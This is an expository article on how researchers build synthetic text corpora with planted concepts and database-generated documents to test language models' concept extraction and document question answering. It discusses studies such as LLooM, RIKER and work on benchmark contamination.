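# Synthetic text corpora with planted concepts for testing language-model extraction

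## Why researchers write their own test documents

A synthetic corpus with planted concepts is a set of documents made to test how well a language model finds the ideas in a body of text. Researchers choose the ideas, have a program or another language model write documents that express them, and record which idea went into which document. The tested model receives only the documents, and the researchers compare its findings with their record, called the ground truth. Extracting ideas with a model is mainly useful for collections too large for people to read closely, such as replies to a government consultation, patient records or social media posts.

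### Listing, assigning and looking up

Suppose a town asks its residents whether the library should open on Sundays, and four people reply:

- "Yes. I work until six every weekday, so Sunday is the only day I could bring my daughter."
- "Only if the staff get paid extra. They gave up their Saturdays already."
- "I'm at the shop from Monday on, so this would suit me. But don't ask the librarians to do it for nothing."
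- "Heating that building for a handful of people is a waste of money."

A careful reader finds three concepts here: people with weekday jobs need weekend hours (first and third replies), staff should get extra pay for Sunday work (second and third), and opening would cost more than it is worth (fourth). A concept is an idea, theme or claim that a document can express in many wordings. The first and third replies make the same point but share almost no distinctive words, so a keyword search would not be enough. Concepts also range from broad themes to specific claims. *MIMDE* (Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues, 2024), an Alan Turing Institute study of free-text survey answers, contrasts the theme "Taxes and vote eligibility" with the claim "Anyone that pays taxes should be allowed to vote".

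Concept extraction involves listing the concepts that occur anywhere in the corpus, here the three above, and assigning each one to the documents that contain it. Pham, Hoyle and colleagues (2023) run these as separate stages in *TopicGPT*, a system that prompts language models to find topics. They also tried a smaller open model, which could assign topics well but could not follow the instructions for generating them. A method that fails to list a concept also cannot assign it to any document.

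Looking up a stated fact is a different and usually narrower task. The question "When does the first resident finish work?" tells the reader what to look for, and the answer is "six". *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Google benchmark for answers that keep to a supplied document, includes some requests of this type, such as one for the famous economists a text mentions. A model could answer every such question correctly and still fail to notice that two of the four residents care about staff pay.

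Coverage, also called recall, and precision measure how well a list of extracted concepts matches the true ones. Suppose a model reads the four replies and returns "weekday workers need Sundays", "the cost is too high", "parking" and "love of reading". Its list includes two of the three true concepts, so its coverage is 2/3, or 0.67. Two of its four proposals are right, so its precision is 2/4, or 0.5. Both scores depend on a matcher, the person or program that decides that "the cost is too high" means the same as "opening would cost more than it is worth".

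### The trouble with existing labels

Researchers write their own test documents partly because text labelled by people is expensive and the labels are open to dispute. Francis and colleagues spent £7,771.83 on human answers and annotations for five survey questions, against £442.87 for a comparable set written by language models. In the *MIMDE* data, all three annotators chose the same set of concepts for only 23% of responses. For *Concept Induction*, Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024) had two members of their own team judge whether political Facebook posts matched four concepts, including "Advocacy" and "Social Justice Focus". Their agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Many of the hard cases have no obvious answer. For example, one post thanked the Pennsylvania Democrats who had organised and voted. A language model counted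 it as advocacy but a human annotator did not, and Lam and colleagues describe such borderline decisions as a grey area.

More careful annotators would not remove all of this. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people judge the answers of language models. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Labelling concepts is a different task from judging answers, but the consequence for an answer key is similar, because a model's answer may differ from the key and still be a good reading of the text. Pham and colleagues looked at five documents where their system and the human label differed and found that each could reasonably carry more than one topic. When they allowed several topics per document, the system gave three of the five the human label as well as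 its own.

Sometimes the labels a test needs do not exist. *Sentence-Level Topic Modeling with Lexical and Contextual Evidence* (2026) needed a topic label for every sentence and found no suitable dataset, so it used synthetic corpora.

### Contamination

Even cheap, undisputed labels can spoil a test if they were in the model's training data. Developers train language models on text collected in bulk from the web, where public datasets are also posted. Contamination is the presence of test texts, their labels or close equivalents in that training data. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) counts any leakage that signals the correct answer to at least one test example. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) includes exact copies, passages with the same meaning, and other examples from the same distribution, such as the other half of a benchmark split at random. If a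 model has trained on an article printed next to its category, "Video games", it may produce the category from memory, and the tester cannot distinguish this from a correct answer based on the article's text.

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured the inflation by deliberately leaking test examples into training data. They first searched their training data for translation test sentences, found about 10% of the test examples already there, and removed those from the tests. Then they trained models of one billion and eight billion parameters with and without the leaked examples. Leaking each sentence together with its translation raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. The smaller model gained about 9 points at most. Leaking only the sentences, or only the translations,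 had small and inconsistent effects. On a later year's test, which had not leaked, the improvement was up to 26 points smaller, which shows that the models had not simply become better translators.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with competition mathematics. They trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on data containing between zero and 3,162 copies of a 5,000-problem test. Scores stayed near the baseline up to ten copies and jumped at around a hundred. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, because the models had memorised solutions.

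Neither experiment involved concepts, so the effect sizes do not carry over, but the translation result suggests that the danger lies in text that appears alongside its answer. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) tests the same distinction by training one model on the test texts alone and another on the texts, prompts and labels together. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar distinction to defend their benchmark. Their documents come from the internet and models may well have trained on them, but the requests are new, and answering new requests about familiar documents is a normal use of a language model. They add that the leaderboard is fair because all the leading models trained on web data. This second argument supports ranking similarly exposed models, but it does little for anyone who wants to know how high a score would be on unfamiliar text, or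 to compare a language model with an older method that has no memory of the documents.

Public labels are hard to keep out of training data. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of a new benchmark soon spread through repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) therefore advises researchers not to publish or share their data and labels until the experiment is over.

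### Wikipedia articles and Congressional bills

Lam and colleagues ran into the problem while testing LLooM, their concept-extraction method. LLooM uses a language model to pull out and condense the relevant passages, groups similar ones, and then uses the model to name what unites each group and write a yes-or-no criterion for it. They compared it with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which received the full documents and a single prompt, and with BERTopic, which clusters documents by numerical similarity and describes each cluster by keywords.

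The test used two public datasets with human topic labels. The researchers sampled 205 of 14,290 Wikipedia articles, which covered 15 topics such as "Language and literature", and 213 of 32,661 summaries of US Congressional bills, which covered 28 topics such as "Education" and "Health". They ran each method ten times on each sample and used GPT-3.5 as the matcher. On 16 runs that they also matched by hand, the coverage figure from GPT-3.5 differed from the hand-matched figure by 0.07 on average.

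| Method | Coverage, Wikipedia | Coverage, bills | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLooM | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| BERTopic | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

LLooM and GPT-4 Turbo were level on the Wikipedia articles, but LLooM was well ahead on the bills because GPT-4 Turbo's coverage was almost a third lower there.

Lam and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 memorised Wikipedia articles' topic labels, since the articles and topics may have appeared together in its training data. This would inflate its Wikipedia score. Memorisation is less likely for the bills because, as Pham and colleagues had noted earlier, the public file that connects bills to topics contains numeric codes and links rather than topic names and texts. LLooM also uses GPT-4, but by Lam and colleagues' account it would benefit less from memorisation because it transforms the passages heavily before asking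 for concepts. Pham and colleagues, whose system also did better on Wikipedia, were more cautious about this explanation. Their system did not reproduce the official Wikipedia topics unless the prompt supplied them as examples, and its score was far from perfect.

The rival explanation is that the bills are harder. The Wikipedia articles average 3,412 tokens (word pieces) and the bill summaries 261, so a bill contains much less evidence of its topic. The bills also have more topics. Because the matcher could use each extracted concept only once, a list of 15 concepts could cover every Wikipedia topic but at most 15 of the 28 bill topics, or 54%. The two samples were about the same size, so each bill topic had about eight documents on average, against about fourteen for each Wikipedia topic. The number of bill topics is also unsettled, since Pham and colleagues count 21 top-level topics.

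BERTopic's result supports this second reading. It returns keywords from the documents it is given, so remembering a topic's name would not help it, yet its score fell further than GPT-4 Turbo's. Pham and colleagues' results for latent Dirichlet allocation also support this reading. This older topic model learns only from word counts in the corpus it is given, so it cannot have memorised anything, but its score for matching the human groupings was 0.64 on Wikipedia and only 0.52 on the bills. Difficulty therefore probably explains a good part of the fall, though it may not explain all of it. LLooM's small loss fits either reading, because the method may be better at short, similar documents or its Wikipedia score may have been less inflated. The two datasets differ in exposure, length, subject and number of topics, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed.

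These results are for models available in 2024 and don't show how current ones would score. Researchers still use the datasets, however. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) used 200 documents from each to test methods that extract concepts from a model's internal activations, again with human-written concepts as the reference.

### Choosing the labels before the text

In ordinary annotation, people read documents and label what is in them. The builder of a synthetic corpus instead starts with a concept, such as "health insurance," and has a generator (the model or program that writes the documents) produce a text that expresses it. After using public datasets, Lam and colleagues had GPT-4 write short paragraphs this way around 40 political concepts.

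Choosing the labels first and then generating documents to match helps with each of the difficulties above. Nobody has to work out the labels afterwards, which removes most of the annotation cost, though someone should still check that the generator followed its instructions. A model is unlikely to have memorised which labels go with which text, even if it has read a great deal on the same subject, because the pairing did not exist before the test. Researchers can also change one property of the documents and hold the others constant. For example, to learn whether length accounts for a gap like the one between articles and bills, they can plant the same concepts in short and long documents and compare the coverage.

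A corpus builder can set two kinds of prevalence independently. Within-document prevalence is the share of a document's sentences that express the planted concept. If two sentences of a ten-sentence letter about the library concern staff pay, it is 20%. Across-document prevalence is the share of documents in the corpus that contain the concept at all. If 30 letters out of 200 mention staff pay, it is 15%. A corpus of 200 ten-sentence letters contains the same amount of evidence, 200 sentences on staff pay, whether every letter has one such sentence or 20 letters are about nothing else.

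## Asking a model to write documents around a chosen concept

After their tests on Wikipedia articles and Congressional bills, Lam and colleagues had GPT-4 write 160 paragraphs about politics, each around one concept from a list they had written by hand. They wanted to vary the length of the documents and the share of each document that concerned its concept, without changing the concepts. They chose politics because the bills and the Facebook posts in their other tests were political.

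### The concepts and the prompt

The list has ten generic concepts, which are broad themes, and four specific concepts under each.

| Generic concept | Specific concepts |
|---|---|
| Election campaigns | Fundraising, candidate profiles, political rallies, campaign promises |
| Government policies | Healthcare policies, education policies, international relations policies, economic policies |
| Political parties | Party platforms, party leadership, party history, party factionalism |
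| Human rights | LGBTQ+ rights, women's rights, racial equality, children's rights |
| Immigration | Border control policies, refugee policies, immigration reform, illegal immigration |
| Economy | Taxes, unemployment, fiscal policy, government spending |
| Healthcare | Universal healthcare, mental health, drug policy, health insurance |
| Environment | Climate change, renewable energy, nature conservation, air pollution |
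| Foreign policy | Trade agreements, war and peace, diplomatic relations, international aid |
| Gun control | Background checks, assault weapons ban, gun control legislation, Second Amendment rights |

Generic concepts are enough for sorting a large collection into subjects, but someone studying how people argue about healthcare would want the specific ones. Lam and colleagues put only the specific concepts into the prompts and expected the generic ones to emerge from several documents together. For example, a paragraph on drug policy and another on mental health would make healthcare a theme of the corpus even if neither used the word.

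For each paragraph the researchers filled in a prompt template, which gives GPT-4 these instructions:

- Write a paragraph about politics with a set number of sentences.
- In some of those sentences, include content related to the chosen concept. The template calculates how many by multiplying the paragraph's length by the within-document prevalence.
- Return two labelled fields: the paragraph, and the sentences from it that relate to the concept.

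If the concept is health insurance, the length is ten sentences and the prevalence is 40%, GPT-4 has to write ten sentences about politics, relate four of them to health insurance, and copy those four into the second field. This field shows which sentences relate to the concept, so a program can count them and a human checker knows where to look. However, GPT-4 fills in the field itself and may leave out a sentence that also touches on the concept.

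### The grid and the checks

The researchers used two lengths, 5 and 10 sentences, and two levels of prevalence, 20% and 40%. They generated 40 paragraphs for each of the four combinations. The lengths roughly match those in the four collections they had used to demonstrate LLooM, which included social media posts and paper abstracts. The average document length in those collections ranged from two to eight sentences.

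A program confirmed that each paragraph had the right number of sentences and that the second field listed the right number. The researchers then read all the paragraphs, about 1,200 sentences, and confirmed that the listed sentences conveyed the concept. This should catch omissions, where GPT-4 failed to express the concept in its instructions, but it does not catch unplanted concepts, which appear in a document but not in the answer key.

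One of the published samples shows how these can arise. It has five sentences, and its planted concept is education policies at 20% prevalence. The first two sentences define politics and describe how policies and laws shape society. The third, which is the planted one, describes education policies as contentious because people disagree about the state's role in public education. The fourth is about strategy and tactics. The last is about how politics influences international relations, diplomacy and conflicts between nations. It comes close to three other concepts on the list (international relations policies, diplomatic relations, and war and peace), but the answer key records only education policies.

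### Four methods on the same paragraphs

Lam and colleagues compared the same four methods as before: LLooM, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and BERTopic. BERTopic clusters whole documents by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts (Grootendorst, *BERTopic*, 2022).

In LLooM, GPT-3.5 writes short bullet points, called fragments, for each document, two to four by default. LLooM then clusters the fragments from all the documents together. GPT-4 proposes concepts from the clusters without having to fit one label to a whole cluster, which helps when a cluster is a mixture. Stanford HCI's *What is LLooM?*, the tool's web page, describes the same steps with the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Finally, a model scores every document against every concept, so one document can belong to several concepts. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language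 models, used both methods and gives this as a difference between them.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo received the full paragraphs and LLooM's prompt for proposing concepts. The researchers ran each method ten times on each cell, for a total of 160 runs. GPT-3.5 was again the matcher.

| Method | Coverage of generic concepts | Coverage of specific concepts |
|---|---|---|
| LLooM | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.98 | 0.55 |
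| GPT-4 | 0.69 | Third |
| BERTopic | 0.46 | Lowest |

LLooM and GPT-4 Turbo both found nearly all the broad themes, but in an average run GPT-4 Turbo missed 18 of the 40 specific concepts and LLooM missed about 12. The difference in the proportion missed, 0.16, is more than twice the matcher's average error of 0.07.

Lam and colleagues also fitted a linear model to estimate how much the method, document length and prevalence each contributed to coverage. For specific concepts, all three had a statistically significant effect, and coverage was higher in longer documents and when more of the document concerned the concept. For generic concepts, they report a significant effect only for the method. LLooM and GPT-4 Turbo scored so close to the maximum on these that changing the documents could hardly have raised their scores.

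Lam and colleagues conclude that LLooM is particularly good at specific concepts, while the GPT-4 models given a single prompt tend towards generic ones. The coverage figures support this, but the contrast looks less sharp in the sample outputs. GPT-4's concepts included "Illegal Immigration", "Immigration Reform" and "Border Control Policies", three of the four specific concepts planted under immigration. GPT-4 could evidently name specific concepts, so a tendency towards generic ones doesn't fully explain its lower score.

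### How often each concept occurs

One possible explanation is that each specific concept was very rare. Lam and colleagues write that they held across-document prevalence constant, but their appendix lists the concepts without the number of documents for each. With 40 specific concepts and 40 paragraphs per cell, each concept probably had one paragraph. LLooM's score of 0.71 supports this. If the researchers had drawn a concept at random for each paragraph, repeats would have left only about 25 of the 40 concepts in a typical cell, and even a perfect method would have scored about 0.64 on the full list.

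On this reading, each specific concept occurs in 2.5% of the documents, and each generic concept occurs in 10% because it covers four specific ones. Comparing generic with specific concepts therefore also compares common with rare ones. GPT-4 Turbo's fall from 0.98 to 0.55 could mean that it tends to give broad labels or that it misses ideas that occur only once.

The prompt's instruction to find "unifying patterns" across the examples may have encouraged the model to overlook rare ideas. An idea that appears in one paragraph out of 40 is not much of a pattern, so a model that left it out would be following the instructions reasonably well. LLooM uses the same prompt on one cluster at a time, and a rare idea can be the main thing the bullet points in a small cluster have in common.

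The rarity of the specific concepts limits how many BERTopic can cover. Its default clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, needs at least two documents to form a cluster, so 40 paragraphs can yield at most 20 clusters. The matcher can use each topic only once, so BERTopic could cover at most half of the specific concepts. LLooM also uses HDBSCAN, but it clusters 80 to 160 bullet points from the 40 paragraphs, and several of these can come from the same paragraph.

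The number of concepts a method returns matters for the language models too. LLooM must have returned at least 28 concepts in an average run to reach a coverage of 0.71, and GPT-4 Turbo at least 22 to reach 0.55. If GPT-4 Turbo had returned 25 concepts, all specific and correct, its coverage would still have been only 0.63. The prompt has a slot for the number of concepts to suggest, and LLooM can return that many for each cluster. Coverage does not penalise wrong or superfluous concepts, so a longer list can only help a method's score. Some of LLooM's lead may therefore come from returning more concepts. Reporting precision, or having every method return the same number of concepts, would show how much.

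### Length and the number of concept sentences

The effect of length is similarly hard to isolate. Prevalence is a share of the document, so doubling the length at the same prevalence also doubles the number of sentences about the concept. Longer documents may therefore seem easier because they contain more of these sentences, rather than because they give a model more context.

| Cell | Document length | Prevalence | Concept sentences | Other sentences |
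|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20% | 1 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 40% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| D | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |

The longer documents may have scored higher just because they contained more concept sentences. Cells B and C are a better comparison because both have two concept sentences per document, and C differs only by adding five sentences of other material. Lam and colleagues do not discuss this pair, but their statistics show which cell scored higher.

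Let A, B, C and D stand for the average coverage in each cell. The effect of length is the average of the long cells minus the average of the short ones, and the effect of prevalence is the average of the 40% cells minus the average of the 20% cells:

- Length effect = (C + D)/2 − (A + B)/2
- Prevalence effect = (B + D)/2 − (A + C)/2

The length effect minus the prevalence effect equals C − B, so if the length effect is smaller, cell C must have scored lower than cell B.

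The linear model's F value for each factor compares the variation that factor explains with the variation left over. It was 22.0 for prevalence and 5.8 for length. Because every cell had the same number of runs, the F value grows with the square of the effect, so the prevalence effect was about √(22.0/5.8) ≈ 1.9 times as large as the length effect. Coverage was therefore lower in cell C than in cell B. Longer documents were harder when the number of concept sentences was held constant, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the length effect alone.

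Prevalence and length had small effects, and both mattered less than the choice between LLooM and GPT-4 Turbo. The F value for the method (227.4) and the coverage figures imply that the prevalence effect was at most about 0.12 and the length effect at most about 0.06.

The results are also less certain than the significance tests imply. The ten runs on each cell used the same 40 paragraphs in a different order, so the tests show whether the result would hold in repeated runs on those paragraphs, but not on 40 new ones. A few unusually clear or vague paragraphs could produce a difference of this size. Using several sets per cell would show whether they did. The extra sets would be easy to generate, although someone would have to check them.

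The linear model also has no interaction terms, so it assumes that length affects every method equally. This may not hold for GPT-4. Here, as with the Wikipedia articles and bills, the researchers gave GPT-4 a random sample of as many documents as would fit into its context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). Forty paragraphs of ten sentences come to nearly 8,000 words if the sentences are as long as those in the sample, so GPT-4 may not have received all of them. In that case, it would have missed concepts in the longer documents because it never received the paragraphs that contained them.

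### The wording of the documents

Both of the sample paragraphs that Lam and colleagues published contain the name of the planted concept. One includes the phrase "education policies", and the other uses "illegal immigration" in both of its concept sentences. A model can recover such a concept by copying a phrase, provided it picks the right one. This is easier than recognising that two residents who never mention "weekday jobs" both need the library to open on Sundays. The specific concepts therefore test whether a method notices a rare phrase among general remarks about politics more than whether it can recognise one idea in different wordings. The generic concepts require more abstraction, but the two best methods had almost perfect scores on them.

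The general remarks are also repetitive. One sample begins by calling politics an "intricate field" and the other a "complex field". For the planted concept of the economy, one of BERTopic's matching topics has the keywords "fiscal, economic, hoping, growth, country, achieve, conflict, individuals, government, having". Six of these ten words, including the odd "hoping" and "having", occur in the definition of politics that opens the education sample. GPT-4 probably used much the same definition in many paragraphs, which led BERTopic to group some of them together. People who write to a consultation would not all begin by defining politics, so BERTopic's low score is partly a result of how GPT-4 writes when it has to fill space.

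GPT-4 wrote the paragraphs and was also one of the tested models. LLooM and GPT-4 Turbo rely on the same model family, so all three may perform better on this text than on text written by people or by another developer's model. This would affect the comparison with BERTopic more than the comparison among the three.

The paragraphs are also very short by present standards. The education sample has 97 words, while the documents in *LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for summarising long texts, average 5,000. In a document of that length, a concept with 20% prevalence takes up about 1,000 words, and one that fills a single sentence has a prevalence well below 1%. The results for 5 and 10 sentences provide little evidence about either case.

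### Science fiction stories with two themes each

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) built a larger corpus inspired by the one from Lam and colleagues, with a procedure that avoids several of the earlier corpus's weaknesses. They used Llama 3 70B to write 2,000 plot summaries of imaginary science fiction stories about first contact with a non-human intelligence. Each prompt combined two of 16 themes, such as humanity's place in the universe, with a style, a mood, a setting, and a question and answer about the aliens. Each theme has about 250 stories on average, so every theme is a recurring pattern.

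The prompt includes an instruction to emphasise the themes without revealing them directly, which makes it harder to recover a theme by copying its name. To reduce repetition, a program collects capitalised words and years from the stories as the model writes them. Each new prompt lists the 250 most common as words to avoid, along with stock openings such as "In the". The program saves each story with the themes from its prompt as labels, but doesn't check that the story expresses them. This matters more here than for the political paragraphs because a model instructed to be indirect is more likely to leave a theme out.

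Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could guess the topics without seeing the documents. They asked it for likely topics of the Congressional bills and of science fiction about aliens. Over 95% of its guesses for the bills were among the official topics, but at most two of its guesses for the stories resembled the planted themes. The political concepts from Lam and colleagues are probably closer to the bill topics. Anyone asked to list ten political issues might well name healthcare, immigration, the economy and the environment, so a model could score well on the generic concepts while making little use of the paragraphs. This is possible even though GPT-4 had never seen these paragraphs with their labels. Running each model once without the documents would show how much of its coverage comes from guessing.

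The results on the stories also show why the number of returned concepts matters. For the 16 themes, TopicGPT, the system from Pham and colleagues, returned only four topics ("Science and Technology" and three subtopics), while LLooM returned 269. A list that long could have high coverage and still be of little use to a reader who wants an overview. Li and colleagues measured how well each method's grouping of the stories matched the planted grouping, not coverage. LLooM scored 0.26 on purity, the share of stories that belong to the main theme of their group. Latent Dirichlet allocation, an older word-count model, scored 0.63. These scores do not contradict LLooM's lead on the political paragraphs, because a method can name the right concepts and still sort the documents badly.

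### Labels for every word

Researchers still have the generator mark its own planted content, but with finer labels and more checking. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026), a study of monitoring which topics a language model is handling, uses GPT-5.6 Luna to write short exchanges between a user and an assistant. A program draws a mix of topics from seven that include legal matters and healthcare, and fixes their order. The model writes a brief from this mix, then writes the exchange from the brief and marks the span of each topic in the question and the answer. Every token therefore has a label, whereas the prompt from Lam and colleagues produces labels for whole sentences.

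The seven topics are balanced across the corpus, and any topic can follow any other. The generator also varies the transitions between topics so that a monitor cannot detect a change of topic just by learning a stock phrase. A critic checks every exchange against its brief and the labelling rules, and the system revises or discards those that fail. This replaces the human reading that was feasible for 160 paragraphs. But the critic is also GPT-5.6 Luna, so it may overlook mistakes that the generator makes.

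## Building documents from databases, templates and edited originals

A language model that writes freely around a chosen concept may omit the concept or add others that the answer key does not list. Corpus builders can reduce both risks by having the model write less or nothing. A program can fill in templates from a database, assemble documents from a set of phrases, or change a few words in an existing document. The answer key then records what the program did rather than what a model was asked to do. The resulting text usually lacks some of the variety of natural language.

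### Templates filled from a database

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, presents RIKER, a test of how well language models answer questions about a collection of business documents. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an enterprise AI company, and the documents are property leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. A program builds the collection in four steps:

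1. It invents pools of people, companies and addresses.
2. It draws on the pools to create the leases, reports and evaluations, and stores the facts about them in a database. The database also records which optional clauses each document contains and which it lacks.
3. It turns each record into a document by filling in a template. The templates vary in style (formal, semi-formal or casual), in the order of their sections and in their standard wording. No language model takes part.
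4. It generates questions and computes the answers by querying the database.

Suppose the database contains three leases:

| Lease | Landlord | Monthly rent | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harbour Estates | $2,000 | January 2025 to December 2025 |
| 2 | Harbour Estates | $3,500 | March 2025 to February 2027 |
| 3 | Northgate Holdings | $1,800 | January 2025 to December 2026 |

One question is "What is the total monthly rent of Harbour Estates' leases in June 2025?" The query selects the landlord's leases that cover June 2025 and adds their rents, $2,000 and $3,500, to get $5,500. The tested model receives the three leases as text, without the table. It has to find the right two, check their dates, pick out the rents and add them. For February 2025 the answer would be $2,000, because the $3,500 lease begins in March.

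This works only if the documents agree with one another. Suppose the program independently invents a sales agent's field report that also mentions the second lease, and the report puts the rent at $3,200. Both $5,500 and $5,200 are then defensible answers, but only one matches the answer key. Similarly, if the program happened to call the third landlord Harbour Estates too, while treating it as a different company, a careful reader would add another $1,800. RIKER avoids these problems by drawing every document from the same pools and storing the relationships first. The agent who closed a lease comes from the same pool as the agents in the field reports and staff evaluations, and a report on a particular lease always names that lease's agent. Real archives contain contradictions, and Roig lists their absence as a limitation.

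The answer key is as reliable as the program. A mistake in a template would affect every document made from it, but it would also be easier to notice than one careless paragraph among hundreds. The database also lets a tester confirm that something is absent. If the tester asks for the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause, or about a person whose name is in the pool but in none of the documents, any specific answer is made up. Absence is much harder to establish in free writing. The paragraph on education policies, for example, came close to three other concepts.

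The drawback is that the documents contain only wordings that someone put into the templates. This matters little for a rent, which is a number however the document is written. It would matter a great deal for an idea such as "staff should get extra pay for Sunday work", because a model could find it by noticing that the same few sentences recur. RIKER's questions are lookups and calculations, so its results show how well models do the reading that concept extraction depends on, but not how well they extract concepts.

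### Stated and absent facts at three lengths

Roig tested 33 models on collections of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, with the whole collection in the prompt. About half the questions concerned one document, 40% required combining several, and 10% asked about things that were not there. The documents are short, at roughly 300 tokens each, so a longer collection has more documents rather than longer ones. Only 11 models took all three tests, because the others did not support such long prompts. Their average scores were:

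| Collection | Documents | One document: correct | Several documents: correct | Absent facts: invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 110 | 86% | 85% | 35% |
| 128,000 tokens | 369 | 84% | 60% | 33% |
| 200,000 tokens | 637 | 73% | 44% | 40% |

Roig's conclusion that combining documents is consistently harder than reading one holds only for the two longer collections. In the shorter, 32,000-token collection, seven of the 11 models did better on the questions that span several documents.

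Part of the gap may be simple arithmetic. The three collections contain 10, 37 and 60 leases, so a question about the total rent of all leases requires 10, 37 or 60 correct readings. If a model reads each rent correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the total right with probability 0.98 to the power of the number of leases:

- 10 leases: 82%
- 37 leases: 47%
- 60 leases: 30%

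Accuracy would therefore fall steeply even if the model read each lease as well in a long collection as in a short one. The political paragraphs had a similar problem, because longer documents also contained more concept sentences. Adding unrelated documents while keeping the number of relevant leases fixed would separate the effect of length from the effect of having more relevant leases.

The figures for absent facts are less certain, especially in the first row, where they rest on about 11 questions. One model, Qwen3-Next-80B, invented answers to 41% of these questions at 32,000 tokens but only 10% at 128,000, which Roig attributes to the small number of questions. A separate test used 150 questions about stated facts and 150 about absent ones. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were almost equally good at finding stated facts (96.7% and 95.1%), but GLM-4.5 invented answers to 2.1% of the questions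 about absent facts and DeepSeek-V3.1 to 17.3%.

In a larger follow-up study in March 2026, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) used RIKER to test 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with more questions and four settings for output randomness. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate of invented answers at 32,000 tokens was 7% on the larger set of questions, compared with 41% on the smaller set. The median model's rate was about 25%.

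The lowest rate that any model achieved was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, 3.19% at 128,000 and 10.25% at 200,000. These figures come from different models, so the ninefold difference between the first and last does not measure the effect of length alone. GLM-4.5 had the lowest rate at the two shorter lengths but was not tested at 200,000 tokens, where Qwen3-Next-80B had the lowest. Qwen3-Next-80B's own rate rose only from 7.04% to 7.99% and then 10.25%, while GLM-4.6's went from 7% to 70%, so the effect of length depends heavily on the model. Each rate also comes from the randomness setting and hardware that gave the model its best result, which makes the models look slightly better than they otherwise would. Roig tested only open models from around the end of 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

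Inventing an answer is similar to an extraction method listing a concept that no document contains. But a question about a named tenant implies that the tenant exists, while a request to list the concepts in a corpus doesn't imply that any particular concept is present. The rates of invented answers therefore don't carry over to extraction, though the method of counting them does. In a corpus built from templates, a tester can identify a false concept by checking the database, which contains everything that went into the documents.

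### Long documents written from a database

Templates work poorly for long, flowing text. In *Beyond Tables*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also start from a database but have Gemini 2.5 Pro write the documents, which average about 43,000 tokens. Their benchmark, Doc2DB-Bench, tests whether a model can rebuild the database from the text.

The procedure leaves the model little room to change the facts. It first breaks each database entry into small pieces of evidence and orders them by entity or by attribute. Gemini then writes the document block by block, adding tags that link each passage to the evidence it expresses. A checking step uses the tags to look for missing or distorted evidence. It also extracts a new database from the finished document and compares it with the original. Documents that fail go back for rewriting. Seven doctoral students checked the final cases.

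This brings back much of the natural language that templates lose, at a length where free writing from a short prompt would be hard to control. It is less certain that each document matches its database, because a model can still add a claim that the database lacks. The re-extraction check also tends to reject documents that Gemini cannot read correctly, so the remaining documents may be easier for Gemini and similar models than ordinary documents of the same length. Unlike RIKER's invented facts, the databases come from public research collections, so some of the answers may already be in a tested model's training data.

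### Labels from a specification and text from a stock of phrases

In a third approach, code sets the labels and then assembles the text from prepared phrases. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to produce court communications, mainly to train a small model that routes such letters within a public legal office. The program also reserves separate phrases for validation and testing, so the design would suit a test corpus too.

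For each letter, the program samples a specification that includes the legal matter, the deadline, whether the court has granted an injunction, and the unit that should receive the letter. Fixed rules turn the specification into labels. For example, an injunction against the institution makes the urgency at least level 3, and a deadline in hours makes it level 4. The program therefore assigns level 4 to a letter with an injunction and a 48-hour deadline before assembling any text. It then picks an opening, a body, phrases that express the injunction and the deadline, and a closing.

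A label cannot contradict the specification, but a phrase may not mean what its author intended. People can check the phrases once instead of checking thousands of letters. A language model helped Antunes and colleagues draft their phrases, and no legal expert had yet reviewed them.

Assembled text can also contain giveaways. If every letter with an injunction were longer than the others, a model could score well by measuring length. Antunes and colleagues guard against this in several ways:

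- They train a simple classifier on surface features, such as length or the presence of a phrase, and require that it predict the label no better than it would with shuffled labels. They also plant known giveaways to confirm that the check can detect them.
- Some surface features are legitimate evidence. If the institution is not a party to the case, the letter probably does not concern it. Such a feature may predict that one label, but among letters that share it, the text must still be necessary to tell them apart.
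- Each piece of evidence has many wordings, and the test phrases are new. No wording may contain a word that always signals the opposite answer.
- A classifier trained on the training templates must recognise the type of court act in every other template. The builders rewrite any template that reads like a different act.

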